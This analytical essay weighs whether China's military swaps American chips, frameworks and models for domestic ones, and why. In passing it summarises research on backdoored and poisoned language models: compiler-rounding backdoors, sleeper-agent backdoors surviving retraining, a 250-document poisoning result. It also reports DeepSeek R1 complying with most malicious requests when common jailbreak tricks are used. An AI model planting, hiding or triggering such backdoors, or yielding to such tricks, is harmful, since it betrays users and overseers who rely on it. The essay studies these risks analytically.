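Huawei's adapter has to keep up with PyTorch, which others control. McMahon reports in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* that a Huawei engineer described the problem at a 2024 PyTorch meeting in Shanghai. Because the adapter is outside PyTorch's main code, PyTorch's developers don't automatically test their changes against it, and a change can break it. Huawei added support for PyTorch 2.10 on 30 April 2026, and two weeks later PyTorch's developers released version 2.12. Huawei has since moved faster,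 and Ascend's *torch-npu 2.14.0* (2026) page dates the adapter for version 2.14 to 15 October.

Users have complained about Ascend's software. McMahon quotes an intern who in February 2025 called working with the Ascend 910B "a road full of pitfalls" and had needed Huawei's engineers to solve some of the problems. Huawei also sent teams to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek to help them move their code to Ascend. A secret military laboratory might find it harder to let those teams in. These anecdotes predate several new releases. By November 2025, Chen Guo and colleagues considered Ascend's drivers fairly stable, though they still found fewer tutorials and compatible libraries than for CUDA.

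Huawei seems to see supporting PyTorch on its Ascend chips as more than a temporary step towards MindSpore. In April 2026, its developers released CANN's *torchtitan-npu* (2026), a plug-in that lets PyTorch's library for training large models run on Ascend.

If the laboratory only needs Ascend chips on the drone, it can keep training on Nvidia chips. It would export the finished detector to ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, and use CANN to convert it for the onboard chip. McMahon notes that some PyTorch operations don't export cleanly. The laboratory would also still need Nvidia chips to train each new version of the detector.

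### Missing operators and different answers

The custom operator is a problem whichever framework the laboratory chooses. Huawei may already have an equivalent, since CANN covers the common operators of the main model types. For rarer operators, users must rely on Huawei, write their own, or combine simpler operators, which usually runs slower.

With the PyTorch adapter, some operators that the AI chip lacks run on the CPU instead. The program still works, but the data has to travel from the AI chip to the CPU and back. If the detector normally takes 40 milliseconds per picture, it processes 25 a second. If running one operator on the CPU adds 30 milliseconds, the rate falls to about 14, below the usual minimum of 20 for slow flight.

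Developers moving code between Nvidia's GPUs and Ascend chips must also handle smaller incompatibilities. For example, Ascend accepts only one memory layout for certain multidimensional data, while Nvidia's GPUs also accept another, according to the documentation for *npu adapter*, a package that helps move the code.

Even when every operator works, the answers will differ slightly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. In the 16-bit format common in AI, the numbers just above 2,048 are two apart. So (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048, because the chip rounds down after each addition, but 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. Chips often use more precise numbers for long sums, so actual differences are usually much smaller, but they can still matter near a threshold. If the drone reports a tank whenever the detector is at least 50 percent confident, it will stop reporting the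 tank when confidence changes from 50.01 to 49.99 percent.

Engineers therefore feed the same picture to both versions and compare the results layer by layer to find where the numbers diverge. Then they run a full test and check individual decisions as well as the overall score. For example, both versions might find 800 of 1,000 tanks, but the new one might miss 30 that the old one found and find 30 others. If the 30 it missed were all partly hidden under trees, the new version has a serious weakness that the overall score doesn't show. If the new version is worse overall, the laboratory can usually retrain it briefly on the Ascend chips and repeat the tests.

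*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* showed that an attacker can build a hidden backdoor that depends on how a compiler rounds numbers, so moving a model to a different chip might also disable or activate such a backdoor. Ordinary tests would not reveal either change.

### What remains foreign

PyTorch with CANN removes the foreign chip but keeps the foreign framework. If the laboratory mainly fears a cutoff, this is a sensible place to start, because losing Nvidia's chips would hurt it much more than losing new versions of PyTorch. If it fears a backdoor in American code, this helps much less, because the laboratory has to trust both PyTorch's developers and Huawei's.

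Huawei also distributes the adapter through a foreign website, PyPI. None of the ten files for version 2.14.0 has provenance metadata, which lets users verify where a file came from. This doesn't indicate tampering, but a laboratory would be safer building the adapter from source or getting it directly from Huawei. Ascend describes the adapter as "for debugging and development purposes only", although its PyPI listing classes it as ready for production.

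MindSpore and PaddlePaddle both rely on foreign software, including Python and NumPy. Huawei's compiler for Ascend builds on LLVM, a compiler project that began at the University of Illinois. PaddlePaddle's GPU edition needs CUDA, according to its installation page, so a laboratory that runs PaddlePaddle on Nvidia cards has replaced only the framework. Hygon's chips use software based largely on that of the American company AMD.

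Chen Guo and colleagues say in one place that Huawei has made CANN fully open source and in another that it has opened the core modules. The difference matters to anyone who wants to inspect CANN, but CANN is more open than CUDA either way.

Some Ascend chips contain foreign parts. In October 2025 the Canadian firm TechInsights reported that samples of the Ascend 910C contained circuits made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese factories that make such chips also depend on foreign equipment, which the Match Act would restrict further.

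### Chinese models in place of Llama

In 2024, AMS researchers who wanted to run a model on their own computers had good reason to consider Llama. The case for it is weaker now because, by September 2026, Chinese companies made the leading open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used comparison. A PLA unit can get a better model from a Chinese developer without having to trust Meta.

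Many of these models were still developed with American technology. DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia chips. A trained model can run on different chips, and McMahon describes a smaller version of R1 running on Ascend. However, the *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia for training after persistent technical problems.

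A model released by a Chinese company can also be built on foreign weights. In January 2025, DeepSeek released six smaller models with R1. It made them by retraining existing models on R1's answers, and two were based on Meta's Llama. A unit that installed either would be running a modified version of Meta's model. If the original had a backdoor, the *Sleeper Agents* experiments suggest that DeepSeek's retraining might not have removed it.

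Training data is the hardest part to make domestic, because Chinese developers collect text from the same international web as American developers, including text generated by American models. In January 2025, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models. If true, this would give OpenAI some influence over a Chinese model without supplying any of its code or weights.

Developers can train a large model with Chinese chips and a Chinese framework. CAICT's 2022 paper describes PengCheng PanGu, a 200-billion-parameter language model trained with MindSpore on 4,096 Ascend chips. In January 2026 Zhipu said it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascend with MindSpore. A military buyer can't tell from a model's weights which chips it was trained on, so the buyer would have to ask the developer for training records to confirm that another Chinese model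 was trained this way.

Chinese models can also cause problems. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 produced code with serious flaws about 19 percent of the time in ordinary conditions. The rate rose to 27 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected that training the model to follow Chinese political rules had unintentionally caused the increase. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it had a commercial interest in the finding. If the finding is correct, it is relevant to the PLA, whose programmers would be much more likely than most to mention Tibet.

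### Flaws in the Chinese frameworks

PaddlePaddle and MindSpore have had the same kinds of accidental flaws as TensorFlow. Before version 2.4, one of PaddlePaddle's audio functions ran user-supplied text as code (CVE-2022-45908). In January 2024 the CVE catalogue added another 18 flaws that Baidu had fixed in version 2.6. Most caused crashes or memory errors, but three let an attacker run commands on the computer. MindSpore's published flaws include operators that read outside their allotted memory or divide by zero when given data of an unexpected shape.

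PaddlePaddle's standard function for saving models has long used pickle, as PyTorch's did. MindSpore's usual format doesn't, so MindSpore is safer than PaddlePaddle for opening files from strangers.

In July 2026 PyPI Stats' *Parallel Distributed Deep Learning* page listed no known vulnerabilities in PaddlePaddle 3.3.1, then the latest version. Baidu's engineers may have fixed them all, or few outsiders may have looked, so a short list of flaws is not evidence that code is safe. Companies and universities around the world have reason to search PyTorch for flaws because they run it themselves, while the Chinese frameworks depend much more on their makers and on Chinese security firms such as 360 to find them.

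The PLA might find out about flaws in a Chinese framework sooner. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. The ministry could in principle warn military users before the public knew. It's unclear how often this happens.

American intelligence can also penetrate Chinese suppliers. In March 2014, newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken into Huawei's internal network and copied some of its source code. An intruder who could also change the code might put a backdoor in CANN, Huawei's software for programming its AI chips. Foreign programmers rarely use CANN, so they would be unlikely to notice the backdoor.

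### The risks before and after replacement

The table applies to a laboratory that replaces Nvidia, PyTorch and Llama with Ascend, MindSpore and a Chinese model. If the laboratory keeps PyTorch, any backdoor in PyTorch remains.

| Risk | What replacement removes | What it leaves | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Hidden functions from Nvidia, PyTorch's developers or Meta | Malicious Python packages, Chinese models built on foreign weights | Intruders or dishonest staff at Chinese suppliers, code that fewer outsiders examine |
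| Poisoning | Deliberate poisoning by Meta | Poisoned web pages and image collections | New Chinese datasets that an attacker could also corrupt |
| Cutoff | Dependence on Nvidia's chips and CUDA | Dependence on foreign chip-making equipment, memory and open-source updates | Shortages or delays at one Chinese company |

Replacing foreign frameworks, chips and models with domestic ones helps most against being cut off from foreign technology and least against data poisoning. If the Hefei academy rewrote its detectors in MindSpore, it would still train them on pictures scraped from foreign games, because its own simulator produced much worse results. Any poisoned pictures among them would affect the detectors in the same way whether the training ran on Chinese or American chips.

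The laboratory would also depend on Huawei for the chip, the compiler, the framework and probably the engineers who solve its problems. If Huawei couldn't buy enough memory, the laboratory might wait months for chips, and it couldn't easily switch to another company's chips because it had written its programs for CANN. PaddlePaddle reduces this dependence by supporting several Chinese chips. New tools such as TileLang also reduce it by letting engineers write a custom operator once and compile it for Ascend, Cambricon and other chips. Chen Guo and colleagues report that some computing centres led by local governments already mix chips from several suppliers.

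A laboratory that kept an old Nvidia machine alongside its Ascend servers could also check each against the other by running the same detector on both and investigating any picture on which they clearly disagreed. This would make a hidden function in one company's chip or compiler much harder to conceal once it activated. The check would not catch a backdoor in the detector's weights, because both machines would make the same mistake.

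## Security fear or industrial policy

Chinese officials, officers and companies that call for domestic AI parts may fear backdoors in American ones, want to sell their own, or believe that only a strong Chinese industry can protect the country if foreign supplies are cut off. An inspection that cleared Nvidia's chips would reassure those who fear backdoors, but it would make no difference to a rival chip-maker or to a planner who expects Washington to stop shipments.

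### The case for a real military fear

An officer doesn't need proof of sabotage to have a good reason to avoid a foreign part. Let p_f be the probability that an enemy can make the foreign part fail in a war, and p_d the same probability for its Chinese replacement. L is the loss if the part fails, and C is the cost of replacing it, including any loss of performance. Replacing the part makes sense if:

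(p_f − p_d) × L > C

In a war, the loss from a disabled chip (L) can be enormous. Suppose the PLA would lose 1,000 units of whatever it values if its target-recognition drones failed on the first day, and 5 units if it used a slower Chinese chip. It should then avoid the foreign chip if an enemy is more likely to disable it than the Chinese one by over half a percentage point. American intelligence agencies have weakened encryption products and broken into Huawei, so an officer could easily believe the difference is that large.

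Some PLA requests fit this fear. Among the more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, Probasco and colleagues found some for AI tools to detect "cyber backdoors." A unit requesting such a tool isn't trying to sell anything. But intruders can also leave backdoors in a network, so these requests may have nothing to do with foreign suppliers.

Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected the university's AI research "to some degree". Reuters included the remark in an October 2025 investigation. Zhu was talking about the supply of technology, not about hidden functions in it.

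The formula depends on p_f, which nobody outside American intelligence knows. A frightened officer and a company that wants the officer's business can both assume that it is one percent.

### The case for market-building

Many of the most explicit warnings come from people with a product or an industry to promote. Guo spoke for China's sensor-makers, and 360 and Baidu helped write the 2020 framework on AI security. Military work is also attractive to suppliers. According to McFaul and colleagues, a company that wins a small public contract may later get invitation-only contracts, which often have higher profit margins than civilian work. Registered military suppliers also gain subsidies and prestige. In 2023 and 2024, 3,789 organisations bid for the AI-related contracts in McFaul and colleagues' dataset.

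Some domestic suppliers are in regular contact with military buyers. Wang Hsiu-wen (2025), of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, examined the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a professional society with more than 13,000 members. A PLA research unit that works on air force communications chairs its council. The other members include UnionTech, which makes an operating system, the processor company Loongson, the graphics-chip company Jingjia Micro and the cybersecurity company Antiy. The society runs an annual exhibition in Beijing where private companies show their products to military buyers.

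Wang argues that council members can learn early what the military needs and so gain an advantage in bidding. A Chinese chip-maker that meets officers regularly could also use those meetings to tell them that foreign chips are dangerous. But Wang doesn't describe any such lobbying or show that a council seat led to a contract.

The PLA seems too small a customer to explain the whole campaign for domestic technology. CSET's dataset contains 2,857 AI-related award notices, and the 2,090 that give a price total $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each. The total leaves out secret contracts, so the PLA's real spending is higher, perhaps much higher. Even so, a Chinese chip-maker would probably gain far more by persuading Alibaba that Nvidia's chips are a security risk than by persuading an artillery academy. That may be one reason civilian bodies write more about foreign technology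 than officers do.

### The case that a market is the defence

A chip-maker needs large orders to pay for its next design, and programmers prefer to write software for chips that many people use. The PLA's public AI contracts are too small to provide those orders. If China wants a supply of military chips that the US can't cut off, its civilian data centres have to buy Chinese chips too, even for work that isn't secret. The rule that new state-funded data centres must use Chinese AI chips would then be industrial policy with a military purpose.

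This argument is persuasive for chips because a stockpile of foreign ones would eventually break or become outdated. Reuters could not rule out that the PLA had stockpiled Nvidia's products before the export ban. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told Reuters that military use of restricted chips would be "a nonstarter, without support, software or maintenance". He was defending the company's exports, but a Chinese planner could cite the remark as a reason to buy from Huawei.

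The argument is weaker for frameworks and open-weight models, because a saved copy keeps working after a cutoff. Switching to a Chinese product protects against a backdoor only if that product is actually safer. The argument can also justify protecting almost any industry, since almost any might be useful in a war. Protection guarantees a supplier customers, which gives it less reason to improve its chips.

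### What each motive would lead to

The three motives should produce different behaviour.

| Question | If people fear backdoors | If they want sales | If they want a secure supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the rules strictest? | Weapons and classified systems | Where buyers spend the most, mainly civilian data centres | Parts that China can't copy or stockpile for long, above all chips |
| How hard do inspectors check Chinese products? | As hard as foreign ones | Hardly at all, beyond the label | Mainly for foreign parts inside them |
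| How specific are the warnings? | They name a mechanism, at least in secret documents | They are vague, or specific only about competitors | They name suppliers and American laws |
| Who gives the warnings? | Officers and engineers with nothing to sell | Companies and the officials who promote them | Both groups |

The known restrictions mostly concern chips. One covers new state-funded data centres, and officials reportedly discouraged use of the H20 most strongly for government and national-security work. None of the sources considered here describes a ban on PyTorch, although a backdoor in PyTorch could do as much harm as one in a chip. This pattern fits a concern about supply better than a fear of backdoors. The rules for classified systems would be much better evidence, but China has not published them. Even a strict rule there might reflect industrial policy, because the military can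 enforce a buy-Chinese policy most easily on its own laboratories.

In the formula above, replacing a foreign part helps only if p_d is lower than p_f, so someone who feared backdoors would want to inspect the Chinese product too. McFaul and Bresnick found many PLA tenders that require domestic technology, but they don't mention any that require tests of its code. The only penalty in Wang's lists of military AI suppliers is a three-year ban from military procurement, which the PLA gave the simulation software maker Huaru in 2024 for breaking bidding rules, not for selling insecure software.

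Regular, demanding audits of Ascend and MindSpore would be the best sign that the PLA worried about sabotage and not just about a supplier's nationality. If the PLA does carry out such audits, it has good reason to keep the results secret. Audits limited to finding foreign components, such as the TSMC-made circuits in the Ascend 910C, would suggest that it worried about supply.

A warning's specificity is less useful than it seems for telling security fear from industrial policy. The most testable Chinese claims about a foreign framework, the 24 flaws in TensorFlow, came from 360, which sells security services. An officer who knows of a real weakness in a PLA system has to write vaguely about it or not at all.

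It matters more who wrote the warning, but the engineers who understand frameworks and chips best often make them for a living, so warnings from people without a product are especially valuable. Haver describes one from June 2024, by researchers at the People's Public Security University of China, which trains police. They reminded readers that an American company had developed ChatGPT, mostly with English texts, and warned that it could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. They plainly objected to the model's American origin, but the ideology they feared would be a problem for them even if nobody had tampered with the model, and they work for the police system, not the PLA.

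### Bans that wait for a Chinese substitute

China has tended to restrict foreign chips as its own become good enough to replace them. For example, its 2026 policy on the H200 was reportedly looser for training than for running finished models. A dangerous chip is dangerous whether or not a substitute exists, so the security argument can look like a pretext.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because C in the formula falls as Chinese chips improve. Suppose an officer thinks an enemy is 0.3 percentage points more likely to disable the foreign chip than the Chinese one. If L is 1,000, the expected benefit of replacing the foreign chip is 3. If C is 5 because the Chinese chip performs worse, the officer should keep the foreign chip. If a better Chinese chip comes out next year and C falls to 1, the officer should switch, even though the foreign chip is no more dangerous than before.

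A Chinese chip company that wanted sales would prefer that a ban on foreign chips wait until it could fill the orders, because an earlier ban would leave customers without chips and make the policy unpopular. A planner who feared a cutoff of foreign supply would also delay the ban, and would import as many foreign chips as possible in the meantime. The delay is therefore very weak evidence of motive.

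A ban that came before any Chinese substitute existed would be much stronger evidence of security fear, because the PLA would be accepting a real loss and no Chinese supplier would gain. Exceptions could also be evidence. A rule that kept Nvidia chips out of missiles but allowed them in isolated laboratories would suggest that officials had thought about how an attack might work. If the PLA knowingly kept buying a Chinese chip with a serious security flaw while banning safer foreign ones, commercial motives would be the more likely explanation.

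### ChatBIT and other military uses of Llama

Researchers' choice of tools can reveal more than their writing about risk. In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (June 2024), Zhang, Li and colleagues presented ChatBIT, a language model for answering questions about military intelligence from public sources. They built it on LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model Meta had released in early 2023.

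The ChatBIT paper has two authors from AMS, three from the Beijing Institute of Technology and one from Minzu University of China. A civilian science fund in Beijing paid for the work, but foreign accounts often describe ChatBIT as the work of the PLA or of AMS. AMS's involvement is still significant, and the paper appeared in *National Defense Technology*, the leading journal in Bresnick's survey.

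The team fine-tuned LLaMA on about 100,000 dialogue records gathered online to make ChatBIT. They compared it with Vicuna-13B, another model built on LLaMA, using four scores that measure how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it gives more accurate and reliable information, but an answer with one wrong date could still match the reference closely. The scores therefore aren't evidence that the team solved hallucination, which was their aim.

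Cheung (2024) gives two examples from the ChatBIT paper in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*. ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, while Vicuna got it wrong. ChatBIT also gave a fuller explanation of how to measure a weapon's contribution to combat power. The examples are encouraging, but the developers chose them, and neither shows that any intelligence unit uses the model.

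Both models in the test started from Meta's weights, so the comparison can't show whether a Chinese base model would have worked as well. The abstract doesn't mention a search for a backdoor in LLaMA or for poisoned records in the new data. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments would have made up 0.25 percent of ChatBIT's records.

Authors in the defence industry used Llama for other purposes. In October 2024 Peng Haojie and colleagues at AVIC, the state-owned aircraft maker, described an air combat simulation in which Llama 2 chose settings for jamming enemy radar. A second program, trained by trial and error, adjusted the jamming from moment to moment. According to Cheung, the combination raised the simulation's reward scores by about 25 to 31 percent. Cheung does not mention any test on a real aircraft.

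In August 2024 Li Guangyun and colleagues at an institute of NORINCO, the state-owned arms maker, presented a conference paper on simulated soldiers and vehicles for training exercises. They worked with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which would plan the units' actions and help them react to terrain and enemy movements. Cheung describes the proposed uses but no test results.

Patent applications also show military researchers planning to use foreign models. Haver lists several:

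| Filed | Applicant | Purpose | Foreign models named |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | AMS War Research Institute | Turning news into data on world events | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| September 2024 | AMS Systems Engineering Institute | Summaries of public intelligence | GPT-4, Llama, Claude and others |
| October 2024 | National University of Defense Technology | Processing satellite images | Llama 2 and Code Llama |
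| December 2024 | AMS Military Science Information Research Center | Chinese news briefs from English websites | Llama and BLOOM |

The War Research Institute's plan was the riskiest, because GPT-3.5 Turbo runs on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI would have received the institute's text and could have ended the service at any time. The following month, it began blocking programs in mainland China from using its service. The data came from the open internet, so the institute may have thought it had little to hide.

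Chinese alternatives were already available. The December application also names Alibaba's Qwen and ChatGLM, a model from Zhipu and Tsinghua University. Geng Guotong, one of the application's inventors, had also worked on ChatBIT. In October 2024, two months after the NORINCO conference paper, another NORINCO institute filed a patent application for an intelligence model built on ChatGLM. Researchers in the same conglomerate could evidently choose either a foreign or a Chinese model.

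These examples are strong evidence against a general ban on foreign models in military research in 2024, whether for security or to help Chinese companies. They also suggest that the researchers didn't see Llama's origin as a serious obstacle. The Chinese authors whom Cheung summarises, some of them police or paramilitary, complained that Llama's training data was too general and contained too little Chinese. But a laboratory can accept the risks of using a foreign model in a chatbot that answers questions about public information and still refuse to use one in a missile.

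### The move to DeepSeek

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, PLA interest in the company grew quickly. By late May, Haver had found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement records from the PLA and the defence industry, the earliest from February. Some references came from the same document, so the number of purchases or requests was lower. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) counted dozens of separate documents requesting DeepSeek-based tools over six months. That is very few for a procurement website that posts around 25,000 notices a day, though most of those notices presumably have nothing to do with AI.

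In March 2025 a unit in Anhui requested a DeepSeek-compatible system for practising cyberattacks. In August another wanted to use DeepSeek to translate documents and analyse flight paths. McFaul and Bresnick also describe requests for systems to direct groups of unmanned vehicles and to produce propaganda.

Chinese media have promoted these uses. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, quotes the state-controlled *Guangming Daily* as writing that DeepSeek was "playing an increasingly crucial role" in making the military more intelligent. Reuters reported that in February 2025 NORINCO unveiled the P60, a vehicle that uses DeepSeek and can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour on combat-support missions. The unveiling does not prove that any unit has received the vehicle. There is better evidence for more ordinary uses, such as managing PLA hospitals, which Wang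 mentions.

The PLA's preference for DeepSeek over Qwen suggests that its switch from Llama to DeepSeek had motives other than avoiding American technology. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that referred to DeepSeek and only one that referred to Qwen. Both are Chinese models with open weights, so a buyer worried mainly about an American backdoor could have chosen either. DeepSeek's fame, its performance and the Communist Party's support for it better explain the difference.

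A model with a Chinese name can be built on an American one. The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s in May 2025 wanted to use "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B to model how objects appear to radar-type and infrared sensors. DeepSeek's only model of that size was a retrained version of Meta's Llama, so the laboratory probably planned to run modified American weights on American chips.

### Requests, purchases, patents and systems in service

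The H100 request is one of hundreds for advanced American-designed AI hardware that McFaul and Bresnick found between 2023 and 2026. In July 2024, a PLA unit wanted 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to offer Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. In July 2025, another unit asked for a server with H20s to run simulations. China's internet regulator did not summon Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20 until July 31, so the unit was probably not defying a warning. But the PLA had not been worried enough about the chip to keep it out of its public requests.

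Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The three CSET reports also can't cover secret purchases, where a ban on foreign parts would be most likely.

The award notices are closer to actual use because they identify a supplier and often a price. Published awards rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent, although CSET gives 16 percent, which doesn't match its own counts. Eleven of the fifteen leading winners were state-owned companies or research institutions linked to defence, with NORINCO among the top three companies. But McFaul and colleagues sort the winners by type of organisation, not by the chips or models in their products, and a Chinese company may still supply servers that contain Nvidia chips.

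Thirty-five patent applications mention Nvidia's A100, compared with 15 for Huawei's Ascend, which suggests that military-linked researchers still relied heavily on American hardware. In June 2025 the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering filed another application, for a system trained on A100s that finds targets in aerial or satellite images. But if the laboratories bought their chips before the 2022 ban, the count doesn't show what researchers would choose today.

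There are signs that the PLA is shifting to Chinese chips. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who examined several hundred PLA tenders from six months of 2025, told Reuters that the PLA was making more use of contractors that claim to rely only on domestic hardware. Reuters could not confirm this. One supplier, Landship Information Technology, advertised a system on Huawei chips that it said could quickly identify targets in satellite images. Such advertising is evidence of what companies think the PLA wants to buy, but not of the PLA's reasons.

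| Evidence | What it establishes | How well it separates the motives |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers and patents | Which parts researchers used or planned to use | Fairly well when they choose a foreign part over a Chinese one, but only for open research |
| Requests | What a unit wanted | Fairly well for foreign products; poorly for Chinese ones, which all three motives would favour |
| Award notices | Who won, and often the price | Poorly, because CSET's totals don't distinguish foreign parts from Chinese ones |
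| Suppliers' advertising | What a company expects to sell | Poorly |
| Systems in service | What the PLA relies on | Potentially well, but there is little public information about their chips and software |

Foreign commentators have their own interests. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and Rizzo told Reuters that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military. If so, selling Nvidia chips to China does less harm, so the company benefits when people believe Chinese officers distrust its products. McFaul and Bresnick want tighter export controls and emphasise the PLA's requests for American chips. Their examples still count heavily against Huang's claim, because a military that couldn't rely on these chips for any purpose would not keep asking for them.

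### American warnings about Chinese models

Americans make similar arguments about Chinese AI. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) warns that anyone who builds on a Chinese model without checking it may inherit a deliberate backdoor. Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute and a former State Department adviser, cites the experiment with 250 poisoned documents, which shows what an attacker could do to any model. He doesn't identify a backdoor in DeepSeek or Qwen.

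In the same article, Fedasiuk treats competition from cheap Chinese models as a threat to national security. He says their share of global AI use rose from 1 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent a year later, which could make America's huge investment in data centres less valuable. He opposes a complete ban and warns against copying China's "protectionist playbook". But he proposes that American cloud companies distribute only models that pass minimum safety tests, which he acknowledges would exclude many Chinese ones.

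The tests would serve a security purpose and also help American companies. In a US government evaluation, DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests that used common tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. Congress has considered a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, where a leak would do the most damage and the state can most easily choose its suppliers. Fedasiuk can fear Chinese models and also want American ones to win customers, and a Chinese official who warns about Nvidia can have the same two motives.
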